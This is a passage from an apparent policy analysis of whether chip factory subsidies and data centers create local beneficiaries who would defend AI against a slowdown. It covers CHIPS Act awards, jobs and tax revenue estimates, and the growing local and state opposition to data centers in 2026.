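The problem of timing probably applies to AI, since a data center or chip factory also brings construction workers who later move on, while its neighbors are there from the start. Traceability may differ. Governors were thanked for clean energy projects that federal tax credits supported, but state governments grant the sales tax exemptions for data centers, so a governor who claims credit for a data center has a reason to defend the exemption. Federal support for AI companies, such as the immediate deduction for servers, is as hard for residents to see as the clean energy credits were.

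Party loyalty may matter less for AI than it did for the clean energy subsidies. Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act without any Republican votes, whereas most states, under governors of both parties, offer data centers tax relief. A politician can therefore defend a local AI project without siding with the other party, unlike the Democrats who voted for solar tariffs. That could change if one party made slowing AI its cause.

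The largest difference is that Congress withdrew money from clean energy companies but left them free to build, whereas a cap on training runs or a halt to data center construction would forbid the activity itself. Cancellations reached $57 billion in 2025, equal to 41 percent of the investment announced that year, yet the Roosevelt Institute found that 49 percent of projects announced since the repeal were going ahead without the full credits. A company that could survive without its subsidy would have much more reason to fight a limit on its activity than the loss of the subsidy. The repeal is therefore better evidence that a government can stop subsidizing AI than that it can slow AI down.

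## Chip factory subsidies and where the beneficiaries are

The July 2025 budget law that ended many clean energy credits also raised the tax credit for chip factories from 25 percent of their cost to 35 percent. President Biden had signed both kinds of support into law within a week in August 2022, and both sent large sums to Republican states. Comparing what happened to them is therefore a useful test of whether local beneficiaries protect a subsidy.

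### How the money reaches chip makers

Under the CHIPS and Science Act, the Commerce Department awards grants for factories and can make or guarantee loans. It normally pays the grants in stages, as a company finishes a building, installs equipment or reaches a minimum level of production. The act also provides a tax credit, now worth $3.5 billion to a company that spends $10 billion on a qualifying factory. Commerce chooses who gets a grant, but any company that meets the rules can claim the credit.

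The tax credit can be worth far more than a grant. Two of the largest recipients of CHIPS Act awards are TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, and Micron, an American maker of memory chips. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) notes that both have expanded their plans so much that their awards cover less than 4 percent of the investment. A 35 percent credit on the same spending could bring them almost nine times as much.

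By January 2025, the Commerce Department had promised 19 companies $30.7 billion in grants and $5.5 billion in loans. Four of those companies accounted for about 84 percent of the total.

| Company | Grants and loans | States | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | $11.6 billion | Arizona | Moved its second factory forward from 2028 to 2027 |
| Intel | $7.9 billion | Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio, Oregon | Delayed its Ohio factory from 2026 to 2030 |
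| Micron | $6.4 billion | Idaho, New York, Virginia | Delayed its first new factory in New York from 2028 to 2030 |
| Samsung | $4.7 billion | Texas | Missed its 2024 target for a factory in Taylor |

The next largest award, to Texas Instruments, was $1.6 billion.

### Jobs and factories so far

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the industry's main US trade group, promised in *Commerce Department Announces First CHIPS Grant Recipients* (2024) that the projects companies had announced would create more than 56,000 chip industry jobs. By January 2026, it had raised the promise to 71,000 jobs in the facilities and 122,000 in construction, according to a copy of its figures on the website Granted AI. These totals include projects that received no grant.

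Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen (2025), in *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act*, estimated how many jobs the act had created. They compared changes in employment in counties that already had chip facilities with changes in counties that had other high-tech industries. They also compared counties with chip factories, which were due to get most of the money, with counties that had other kinds of chip facility. They found about 110 extra jobs per affected county by the first method and 180 by the second. That comes to 15,000 or 16,000 chip jobs nationwide, plus 15,000 to 30,000 in related industries. Construction employment clearly rose, but the evidence on total employment in these counties was mixed.

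These gains are relative to what would have happened without the act. Semiconductor employment itself stayed between 200,000 and 205,000 through 2024 and fell to about 190,000 by early 2025, according to NBER's *Job Growth in Counties Targeted by the CHIPS and Science Act*. Residents of these counties could therefore easily have missed the effect.

Few of the subsidized factories are finished. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported in December 2025 that companies had completed one of 40 projects. TSMC's first Phoenix factory has been making chips since about the start of 2025, but the last projects aren't due until 2033. *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, puts grant payments at $13.1 billion by April 2026. Intel had received $7.9 billion of that under a special deal. The other companies had received less than a quarter of the grants the Commerce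 Department had promised them.

### Spreading contracts across districts

Defense contractors often spread a weapon's suppliers over many states and congressional districts, so that canceling it would eliminate jobs in most of them. Franklin Spinney, a Pentagon analyst, called this political engineering. Lockheed Martin advertised that its F-22 fighter supported 95,000 jobs in 44 states. The strategy doesn't always work. In 2009, after President Obama threatened a veto, the Senate voted 58 to 40 against buying more F-22s, and the Air Force got 187 of the 750 it had first planned.

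The CHIPS factory awards are much more concentrated. By July 2026 Commerce was supporting 49 projects at 24 companies, but many of the awards outside the main chip states are small. NIST's *CHIPS Program Office Awards*, the official list, includes $53 million for HP in Corvallis, Oregon. NIST also lists $75 million for a factory in Covington, Georgia. A power chip plant in Youngwood, Pennsylvania, got only $3 million, so the district's representative has little funding to defend.

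The act's research money was spread more widely, the way money for a weapons program is. The Commerce Department had $11 billion for research and development, and awarded $7.4 billion of it to Natcast, a nonprofit that was to run a national chip research center. Natcast signed up 200 companies and academic institutions as members, and planned facilities with partners in New York and Arizona. A separate institute had more than 100 members and planned seven regional hubs.

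Breadth alone did not protect research funding, the broadest part of the CHIPS Act. According to GAO, Commerce canceled $7.8 billion of research awards, including all of those to Natcast, which Commerce said the government had set up illegally. By contrast, as of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had not identified any factory award that Commerce had publicly rescinded or reduced.

The research bodies were vulnerable partly because they were new. Most of their members were still waiting for benefits, and canceling the awards left no factory half-built. The Commerce Department also canceled the awards by letter, without a vote in Congress. Spreading contracts gives legislators a reason to vote for a program, but it does little to protect a program that an agency can end without their approval.

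### A call for repeal, a larger credit and a stake in Intel

In March 2025 President Trump urged Congress to "get rid of" the CHIPS Act. He complained that companies took the money without spending it and argued that tariffs would do more to bring factories to the United States. Congress left the act in place and four months later increased the tax credit.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tried to renegotiate the grants instead, suggesting the government should pay 4 percent or less of a project's cost. TSMC and Micron met that target by promising to invest more. No company publicly gave up grant money to meet it, and Micron received an extra $275 million. The administration hasn't abandoned tariffs, but Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* reported that companies committed to manufacturing in the United States would be exempt.

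In August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to China. Later that month Intel gave the government 9.9 percent of its shares in return for $8.9 billion in grants it had already won. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) describes court documents in which a Commerce lawyer warns Intel against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation." The board recorded in its minutes that the terms were unattractive, but approved the deal two days later. An Intel shareholder has sued, calling the deal extortion. Intel's lawyers say the board negotiated and got better terms, including immediate release of the money.

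This episode fits poorly with the argument that subsidies make companies politically powerful. Intel was one of the act's largest beneficiaries, and its dependence on the government made it easier to pressure. A company waiting for public money may be reluctant to fight the administration over anything else, including a slowdown.

But the deal also gave the government a direct interest in Intel's success. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the government's shares were worth about $61 billion in late June 2026 and $24 billion in early November. Trump boasted in July of having made "60 or $70 billion." A president who takes credit for such a gain has some reason to avoid policies that would reduce demand for chips. Voters probably have only a weak interest, though, because a rise in the value of the shares doesn't change anyone's income.

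Commerce also dropped the construction milestones that Intel had not yet met. All six of Intel's subsidized projects now count as complete, even though the Ohio factory is unfinished and Intel has warned that it may cancel it if it can't find enough customers. Commerce has since taken shares in several other companies in exchange for awards.

### Why chips fared better than clean energy

Local benefits can't be the main explanation, because they did not save the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy credits. No Republican voted for that act, while 17 Republican senators and 24 House Republicans voted for the CHIPS Act, so Republicans could defend chip subsidies without defending a Democratic program. Security was one reason for the CHIPS Act's broad support, since most advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. In Columbia SIPA's *Faculty Spotlight*, Verhoogen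 suggests that bipartisan concern about national security probably mattered, along with the supply problems the pandemic had exposed. Enlarging the chip credit was also easy for Republicans because it was a business tax cut in a bill full of tax cuts.

Local interests are more visible in the campaign to keep the credit, which covers only factories whose construction begins by the end of 2026. Mike Crapo of Idaho and Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate's tax committee, called for an extension in August (Leddy, *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion*). In November, John Cornyn of Texas and Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a bill to extend the credit by five years (박, 2026, *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력*). All four senators represent states with major chip plants.

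However, most of these states had large chip plants long before the act. Micron has been in Idaho since 1978, Intel has been in Oregon since the 1970s, and Samsung opened its Austin factory in 1996. Crapo and Wyden had sponsored a bill for the credit in 2021. Their support seems to reflect an established industry winning a subsidy and then defending it, rather than policy feedback. New factories may strengthen that industry, but nobody can yet point to a vote that the factories changed.

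Security and bipartisan origin therefore seem more important than new local beneficiaries, although two programs are too few to be sure. The canceled research awards are a reason not to rely too heavily on either explanation, because they came from the same bipartisan law and had the same security purpose.

The credit's future was still uncertain in early December 2026. *Top Business Groups Urge Congress to Extend, Expand Successful Semiconductor Tax Credit* (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2026) describes a letter from 18 trade groups, representing industries from AI and cloud computing to defense, that asked Congress to keep it. Michel (2026), in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the credit a subsidy for data centers and urges Congress to let it expire. A politician can evidently support chip factories without supporting the AI companies that buy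 their chips. EY (2026) reports that Wyden endorsed the chip credit in the same period that he proposed a new tax on data centers and an end to their existing investment incentives.

### How far a training cap would hurt the factories

The argument's fourth premise is that a slowdown would harm what beneficiaries want to protect. Whether this is true for chip factories depends on how much of their output goes to frontier AI.

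About 59 percent of the award money went to projects for the most advanced processors and 20 percent to projects for the most advanced memory. AI data centers use both, but so do phones and laptops. If output is roughly proportional to the award money, AI can account for at most 79 percent of what the subsidized factories will make, and probably much less.

A training cap would affect only the part of the subsidized output that developers use to build frontier models. Epoch AI's figures put that use at less than a quarter of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic grow to 80 percent of the total. If they still used half of that for R&D, the share would be 40 percent. Multiplying these shares gives a rough range for how much of the subsidized output would serve frontier R&D.

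| Assumption about the most advanced chips | If frontier R&D uses 25% of AI computing | If frontier R&D uses 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Half go to AI | 10% of subsidized output | 16% |
| All go to AI | 20% | 32% |

Even 10 percent may overstate the direct loss today, because a cap would stop only the largest training runs, and companies short of computing for inference would buy some of the chips that developers no longer needed. The loss could be larger if a cap made investors doubt that AI would keep improving, since factories sell new chips and so depend on customers continuing to expand. TSMC brought its second Phoenix factory forward by a year because of demand for AI.

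Chip makers have a stronger reason to oppose a halt to data center construction than a training cap, because a halt would do them far more damage by leaving new AI chips with nowhere to run. Nvidia, perhaps the company with the most to lose, designs AI chips but owns no factories and received none of the CHIPS factory awards.

Congress hasn't voted on a training cap, but it has considered other limits on the chip industry. In December 2026 Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed bills to tighten restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Concern about China is therefore a reason both to subsidize chip makers and to restrict their sales. It could lead lawmakers to oppose a training cap if they believed a cap would let China catch up, or to support one if they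 came to see frontier models themselves as a threat.

### Where chips matter more to the economy

The chip industry employs only about one in 800 American workers. But in South Korea, chips made up about a fifth of exports in 2024, and in Taiwan, TSMC alone accounts for more than a third of the stock market's value. A fall in demand for AI chips would affect savings and tax revenue throughout both countries, as well as jobs in factory towns. People there hardly need to see a new factory open to know that they have a stake in the industry.

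Taiwan and South Korea also subsidize chip making. SEMI, an international industry association, cites their research tax credits, along with Japan's grants and tax reductions, as reasons for Congress to extend the American credit. The Data Center Coalition argues similarly about state tax breaks. An international AI slowdown would need Taiwan and South Korea to cooperate, because their companies make most of the advanced processors and memory that AI uses. Their governments could resist a slowdown even if American factory towns did not.

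## How many jobs and how much tax revenue data centers bring

Chip subsidies went mostly to a few states, but data centers operate in nearly every state, so they could give many more communities a reason to defend AI. How strong that reason is depends on how many people a data center employs, how long their jobs last and who collects its taxes.

### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

A data center employs builders during construction, and technicians and guards once it is running. It also supports jobs at suppliers and at the shops and restaurants where these workers spend their pay. *Data Centers in Virginia*, a report by the state legislature's audit agency, JLARC, says that about 1,500 people work on a site at the height of construction. Once finished, a typical 250,000-square-foot building needs about 50 workers, half of them contractors. One building takes 12 to 18 months to construct,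 though a campus of several can take five years or more.

JLARC also commissioned an estimate of the industry's effect on jobs across Virginia, averaged over the 2021 to 2023 budget years.

| Jobs in Virginia | From construction | From operation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 35,000 | 4,400 |
| Contractors at running sites, suppliers and local businesses | 24,000 | 10,600 |
| Total | 59,000 | 15,000 |

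Construction accounts for four-fifths of these 74,000 jobs, which make up just over 1 percent of the state's employment. JLARC concluded that Virginia would have to keep building data centers to maintain the same benefit. About 68 percent of the investment pays for equipment, especially servers, and most of that money goes to companies outside the state.

### How input-output models produce large totals

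Estimates of jobs at suppliers and restaurants come from an input-output model, not a count. The model starts with a table of what each industry buys from every other. When a data center pays an electrical contractor, the contractor buys cable and pays wages, and the workers spend those wages on groceries. Each round of spending is smaller than the last because some of the money goes to taxes, savings and imports.

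Suppose people and companies spend 60 cents of every dollar they receive within the area. The original dollar produces 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or $2.50 of spending. If they spend 80 cents, it produces $5, so a modest change in one assumption doubles the result. The model then converts spending into jobs by assuming that each industry needs a fixed number of workers per dollar of output. It also assumes that these workers are available without being taken from other work, so it counts an electrician's job as supported by the data center even if the electrician would otherwise have wired a hospital.

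The best-known national estimate comes from PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2026), which the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, paid for. It puts direct employment in 2024 at 1.0 million jobs and the total at 5.5 million. Of the 4.5 million additional jobs, 2.8 million come from running data centers and 1.7 million from building and equipping them. The total grew by about 780,000 in one year, mainly because companies spent more on buildings and servers, while direct employment grew by 300. PwC cautions that the industry supports these jobs but may not have created them, and that the model ignores shortages and price changes.

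The starting figure of 1.0 million matters as much as the multiplier. PwC counted everyone in a government category that covers data processing and web hosting as well as data centers, then added similar jobs at other technology companies. Food & Water Watch's *Artificial Jobs* (2026) criticizes an earlier PwC estimate for using the same category. Virginia had about a third of the country's data center capacity in 2024 but only 4 percent of the category's jobs, so most people in the category probably don't work in data centers. The report estimates that data centers had as few as 23,000 permanent workers nationwide.

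Food & Water Watch campaigns for a national moratorium, but JLARC's figures support a similar conclusion. JLARC counted just over 8,000 employees and full-time contractors at Virginia's data centers in the 2023 budget year. If Virginia has a third of the industry, the national total is around 25,000, or one-fortieth of PwC's figure.

Estimates for Virginia alone also vary widely. JLARC estimates 74,000 jobs, PwC estimates 201,100, and Tony Howard, head of the Loudoun County chamber of commerce, cites an industry figure of more than 112,000. The higher figures cover later years, when companies were building more, but growth alone probably doesn't explain so wide a gap.

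### What happened in counties that got a data center

An input-output model can't show whether a county would have grown without data centers. Companies choose places with cheap land, power and fiber-optic cables, and those places were growing faster than others before the data centers arrived.

In Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, the economists Dany Bahar and Greg Wright dealt with this problem by using projects that companies had announced and then canceled. Companies had chosen those places too, so later growth there suggests what would have happened without a data center. The study covers about 1,500 facilities and 52 canceled projects. After a county's first large data center opened, employment rose over a decade by 56 percent in data processing and 43 percent in telecommunications, or roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. Wages did not change, and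 home prices rose by 2 to 5 percent.

The telecommunications jobs appeared in counties with hyperscale data centers, which companies such as Google and Meta build for their own use, but not in counties with colocation centers, whose owners rent space to other companies.

These findings replaced much larger ones that news reports still repeat. An earlier version of *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Bahar and Wright, 2026) compared counties that had data centers with weighted combinations of counties that never had one. It estimated that total private employment rose by 4 to 5 percent, or about 4,400 jobs in the median county, and that wages rose by 3 percent.

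In *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, Georgia Tech researchers Yue and Zeng (2026) compared counties before and after their first data center opened with similar counties that had none. Employment rose by 0.9 percent in the first three years and by about 3.5 percent in the longer term, while wages eventually rose by 5 percent. But the gains were in metropolitan counties, where employment rose by 4.1 percent. In less populous counties, the effect on jobs and wages was negligible, though rural unemployment fell slightly. Georgia Tech's *The economic impact of data centers* explains that rural facilities bring in many specialized services from elsewhere, so little of the spending reaches local businesses.

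*Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) uses a shift-share design, which uses facts that predate the boom to predict where data centers will grow. It multiplies each county's distance from long-haul fiber cables by the growth of data center revenue in China. It also multiplies each county's share of the urban college-educated population in 1980 by revenue growth in the rest of the world, excluding the United States. Growth in China is not a response to conditions in any particular American county, so if employment rises most where these formulas predict data centers, the data centers are a plausible cause.

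By this method, when a county's cumulative data center revenue rose about 2.7-fold, its total employment in 2020 was 3.9 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. The effect on construction employment was about eight times as large in 2005 as in 2020, as one would expect if builders leave once construction ends.

Counties with many graduates in 1980 had other reasons to prosper in the internet age, which weakens the design. When the researchers compared counties only with others in the same state, the employment effect fell to 2.6 percent and was no longer statistically significant. In a later version, Alvarez and colleagues replaced the measure of graduates with one based on terrain and access to fiber, and again found gains in employment, payroll and wages.

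### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement about total jobs probably comes from which counties studies use for comparison. A county that no company ever considered is a poor guide to how a county with good power and fiber would have grown without a data center. Counties where projects were canceled are a better comparison, but there are only 52 canceled projects, and companies may have canceled some because of local problems that also affected employment.

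The studies also measure different things. Bahar and Wright's estimate of 100 to 200 jobs covers only growth in the industries closest to data centers, so it may leave out some builders and shop workers. Alvarez and colleagues measured the accumulated growth of a county's whole data center industry, which can include dozens of facilities. Yue and Zeng started from a county's first facility, but counties that attracted several more within five years had larger gains.

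Studies disagree about wages partly because they define them differently. In the first version of their paper, Alvarez and colleagues used the total wages reported on a county's tax returns, which rise if more people work there, even if nobody gets a raise. Total wages rose by 5.9 percent by 2020, and so did the number of returns, so wages per return hardly changed, which is close to what Bahar and Wright found. Yue and Zeng's wage gains come from metropolitan counties, where pay might have risen anyway.

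For a single data center in an ordinary county, the smaller estimate is more believable. A gain of 3.5 percent in a county with 100,000 jobs would be 3,500 jobs, which is hard to attribute to a facility with 50 to 200 staff. Bahar and Wright's earlier paper also cites a Texas study, described in Hicks's *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, that found no measurable effect on total employment. A large cluster near a city could still have a much larger effect.

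### Loudoun County's revenue and the state's bill

Tax revenue is a much stronger reason than jobs for a county to want data centers. Loudoun County, outside Washington, has the highest concentration of them in the world. It expects them to produce $1.3 billion in tax revenue this year (Sowers 2026, *Virginia pushes back on data centers*), or about $3,000 for each of its roughly 440,000 residents.

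Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026) reports that data centers provide almost 40 percent of Loudoun County's tax revenue and that the county has cut property taxes by about 30 percent over the past decade. *FY 2027 Budget* (2026), by the residents' group Loudoun Coalition, attributes 45 percent of local taxes, and 69 percent of the increase in them, to data centers. Rizer (2025), of the county's economic development office, says in *Workloads, Watts, and Where They Land* that data centers occupy less than 3 percent of the county's land. Because they employ few people, they also add few cars to the roads and few children to the schools.

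Other counties collect much less. JLARC calculated that over five years, a data center with $150 million of computer equipment could owe anywhere from $0.4 million to $10.8 million in tax on it, depending on the Virginia county. Some counties cut their rates to attract the industry. But even a modest data center presence can affect household tax bills. Data center revenue helped Louisa County, where data centers are under construction, cut its personal property tax rate by 15 percent, according to Cville Right Now's *Data center revenue helps Louisa County cut personal property tax rate*.

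Loudoun collects property tax, while the exemption applies to sales tax, most of which would go to the state. Virginia Business reported that the exemption cost $685 million in the 2023 budget year and $1 billion in 2024, before reaching $1.6 billion in 2025. According to GMU CARE's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2026), JLARC found that each dollar of exemption brings the state about 48 cents in other revenue. At that rate, the net cost in 2025 was roughly $830 million, or $95 per Virginian. Loudoun's residents bear part of that cost, but their share is tiny compared with what their county receives.

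In June 2026 Virginia kept the exemption but added a two-year tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on electricity used by data centers. Howard, speaking for Loudoun's businesses, called the tax a troubling message to the industry. Unlike Howard, the Loudoun County Democratic Committee opposed the exemption, in its *Statement of Support for Eliminating Tax Exemptions for Data Center Equipment*.

That position makes financial sense for Loudoun if the data centers would stay anyway. Bahar and Wright found that in hyperscale counties, state incentives equal about 2 percent of construction investment, and that power, land and fiber determine where companies build. In colocation counties, incentives equal 62 percent of investment and could matter much more. Ending an exemption would therefore probably do little to slow the companies that build the largest AI data centers. These companies still have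 reason to lobby to keep the exemption, since 2 percent of a $2.5 billion campus is $50 million.

### One campus compared with a battery plant

Meta broke ground on a large campus in Sarpy County, Nebraska, in 2017. According to company figures printed with an excerpt from Bahar and Wright's *Data Centers And Local Labor Markets*, the project involved an investment of more than $2.5 billion, over 1,300 construction workers at the peak and more than 300 permanent jobs. The table compares the campus with the original plan for the Kentucky battery plant that Ford and SK On later scaled back, on the generous assumption that every worker lives in the county.

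| | Meta campus, Sarpy County | Battery plant, Hardin County |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $2.5 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Permanent jobs | 300 | 5,000 |
| Permanent jobs per $1 billion | 120 | about 860 |
| Share of the county's adults | about 0.2% | about 6% |

The battery plant would have employed seven times as many people per dollar as Meta's data center. Its workers and their families could have decided a close county election, while Meta's staff would rarely be numerous enough to affect the result.

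Data centers can bring more jobs per resident to a small town than to a larger place. De Soto, Kansas, has 7,000 people and expects 150 to 200 data center jobs, according to Straight Arrow's *What satellite images of the night sky say about the economic impact*. That is one job for every 35 to 47 residents, though many of the workers will probably commute from elsewhere.

Newer data centers employ even fewer people per dollar. Food & Water Watch calculates that companies building data centers in Virginia have announced one permanent job for every $54 million invested since 2020, or about 19 per billion. Companies in other industries there announced one for every $322,000, or about 3,100 per billion. Anthropic promised 800 permanent jobs from its plan to spend $50 billion on data centers, or 16 per billion.

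### Who still has a stake after construction ends

Data centers employ so few permanent workers that they are unlikely to create a mass constituency. Their most likely local defenders are building trades unions, landowners and the county governments that collect taxes from them.

The unions represent electricians, pipefitters and other skilled construction workers, who get a lot of work from data centers. A fully trained electrician in Virginia can earn about $56 an hour. A union in Northern Virginia told JLARC that its apprenticeship program had grown from 300 to 500 people per course because of data centers. The boom has therefore enlarged an already organized group, as self-reinforcing feedback requires.

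When electricians finish one data center, they can often move to another nearby. In Northern Virginia, the union's stake should last as long as companies keep building there. In a county with a single campus, most of the workers leave once it is built. The unions need new construction, so a cap on training runs would hurt them only if it led companies to cancel buildings.

Landowners are less dependable supporters. Someone who has sold a farm to a developer already has the money and no longer needs the industry to grow. Owners who lease their land, or still hope to sell it, have more reason to stay involved. Homeowners may also gain if home prices rise by 2 to 5 percent, but few are likely to trace the increase to a data center, and the increase hurts renters.

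County governments have the most lasting stake in data centers, through tax revenue that depends on continued investment. Servers lose taxable value as they age, and companies typically replace them about every five years. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia's Loudoun County considers revenue stabilization fund* reports that Loudoun overestimated its revenue one year because companies upgraded their equipment more slowly than expected. Because Sanders's draft moratorium covers upgrades, it would gradually reduce the revenue from existing data centers. A training cap would reduce revenue much less, provided that companies kept buying servers for other work.

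But a county that needs data centers can still tax and restrict them. Prince William County, Loudoun's neighbor, raised its tax rate on computer equipment from $4.15 to $4.50. In Occoquan District's *Prince William County Fiscal Year 2027 Budget*, a county supervisor presented the increase as a way to shift the burden off residents. Loudoun ended automatic approval of new data centers in March 2025 and is putting some of its data center revenue in a fund to cushion a future decline. One resident, a retired science teacher, said at a county open house that she would pay up to $1,500 more a year in property tax if that would stop the data centers.

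## Local opposition to data centers

Prince William County has raised its tax on data centers. In April 2026 it also abandoned a plan for as many as 37 of them on 1,700 acres beside the Manassas battlefield, after defending the project in court for years.

The third premise of the argument about AI spending is that the groups that gain from it outweigh those who lose from it. Until recently this seemed true of data centers. Governors competed for them, and in 2023, 69 percent of Virginia voters said they would be comfortable with a new one in their community. By March 2026 that share had fallen to 35 percent, according to a Washington Post-Schar School poll of 1,101 registered voters (Halper, Clement and colleagues, *In this U.S. hot spot for data centers*).

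### From courting data centers to restricting them

Data Center Watch, a project of the research firm 10a Labs, found that opponents blocked or delayed at least 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) gives the tracker's count for the first three months of 2026 as 75 projects worth $130 billion. Brookings describes this as roughly as many as in all of 2025, so the tracker has probably revised its earlier count of 48 upward.

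These totals combine canceled projects with projects that may have been delayed by only a few months. *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026) counted at least 88 cancellations since 2021. In February, before the states had acted, *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, 2026) argued that aging power grids and slow connections were a far greater threat to construction than local opposition.

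More than 50 counties had banned data centers by May, almost all of them temporarily. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that by August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction. Public opinion doesn't fully explain where the bans are. Clark and colleagues found similar support for a state ban in Texas and Michigan, but 12 Michigan counties had a ban and only one Texas county did. Texas counties have little power over land use, so opponents there, like those near the Kentucky battery plant, often have no local decision to fight.

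New York imposed the first statewide moratorium on data centers on July 14, 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the state's environmental agency to stop reviewing incomplete permit applications for data centers that can draw at least 50 megawatts, while another agency studies their effects on electricity, water, air and noise. Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* lists exemptions for data centers used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. Quartz reported that the pause can last at most a year. State legislators had passed a stricter bill that would cover data centers of 20 megawatts or more. In December, Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* that the bill was on its way to Hochul.

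Three weeks after New York's order, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas told regulators to stop approving new grid connections for data centers until they had audited every pending project. The law firm Linklaters called this a sharp shift for a state that had courted the industry. Other states have preferred regulation to a pause. In Washington, for example, the governor backed tighter rules in December while campaigners asked for a moratorium (Sundberg, 2026, *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*).

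Some states also moved to limit their tax breaks for data centers. Arizona's budget freezes the sales tax exemption for data center operators through 2029 (Priest 2026, *Data centers dominated 2026 session*). In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker put future tax breaks on hold less than a week after lawmakers ended their spring session without acting (Raju 2026, *Future data center tax breaks on hold*). Hochul said she would seek to repeal New York's exemption for large data centers.

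Virginia kept its tax exemption for data centers, although 67 percent of its voters wanted to end it. Governor Abigail Spanberger had asked what the state's legal exposure would be "if we're breaking contracts" and said Virginia should keep its commitments. An unpopular tax break can therefore survive if companies hold agreements that are costly to break.

### How one town stopped Maine's pause

Maine nearly acted before New York. In April 2026 its legislature voted to block permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill. In her veto letter (Office of the Governor of Maine, 2026), she called a moratorium appropriate but objected that the bill did not exempt a $550 million project in the town of Jay.

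Jay's paper mill had closed in 2023, and earlier attempts to redevelop the site had failed. The data center's developers expected to create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. Town leaders, county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce wrote to Mills in support of the project, and she said she would have signed the bill if it had exempted Jay. The Maine Monitor's *Jay data center can proceed after clearing legislative hurdle* reports that the House voted 72 to 65 to override her veto, well short of the two-thirds needed.

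This is close to the evidence Campbell asks for, a government decision that would have gone the other way without a policy's beneficiaries. But Jay was defending the prospect of a recovery and had not yet received any jobs or tax revenue from the project, so earlier spending on data centers had not created this constituency. The town's supporters also needed only an exemption for one site, and would have left the rest of Maine under a moratorium. Mills also signed a separate law that barred data centers from business incentives, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers*.

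### The votes of November 3

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and chose the more restrictive outcome in 40. They approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers, including five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and rejected 13 that favored data centers (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

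The result is less sweeping than it appears from the total. Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes, including four on land in one town, Wilmington. Illinois held seven, all nonbinding.

Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* shows that many local measures also begin as petitions against a particular project. In Wilmington, opponents of a $6 billion data center needed 1,122 signatures and filed 1,529. A town whose residents are content with a data center has no such petition, so we can't infer from these votes how an average town would have voted.

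Opposition extends beyond towns that held a vote. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). The result in Boulder City, Nevada, is harder to attribute to petitions, because the city itself put a proposal to allow data centers on the ballot, and voters rejected it.

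The same election brought critics of data centers into higher office, despite a pro-AI campaign fund that had started with $140 million. In *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections*, Data Center Watch (2026) found that 35 percent of the 34 newly elected governors it examined supported a ban or moratorium. Half of the Democrats did, compared with 8 percent of the Republicans, a wider partisan gap than exists among voters.

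### What the surveys measured

Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* describes a survey of 8,512 adults in January 2026. Thirty-nine percent thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment and 4 percent mostly good. The figures were 38 and 6 percent for home energy costs, and 30 and 6 percent for the quality of life nearby. Views of the economic effects were more favorable. Twenty-five percent thought data centers were mostly good for local jobs and 15 percent mostly bad, and the figures for local tax revenue were similar. People who had heard a lot about data centers were more negative about all five effects than those who had heard a little.

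Other surveys asked whether people would accept a data center in their own area. Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) and Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) describe a survey that researchers at Harvard and MIT designed. The University of Pennsylvania published another in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, and the University of Virginia published a third in National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported similar results from Gallup polling.

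| Survey | Date | People surveyed | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard and MIT | November 2025 | 1,000 | 40% | 32% |
| Gallup | March 2026 | 1,000 | 27% | 71% |
| University of Virginia | June 2026 | over 3,200 | under 20% | 65% |
| Annenberg | June and July 2026 | 1,320 | 14% | 61% |

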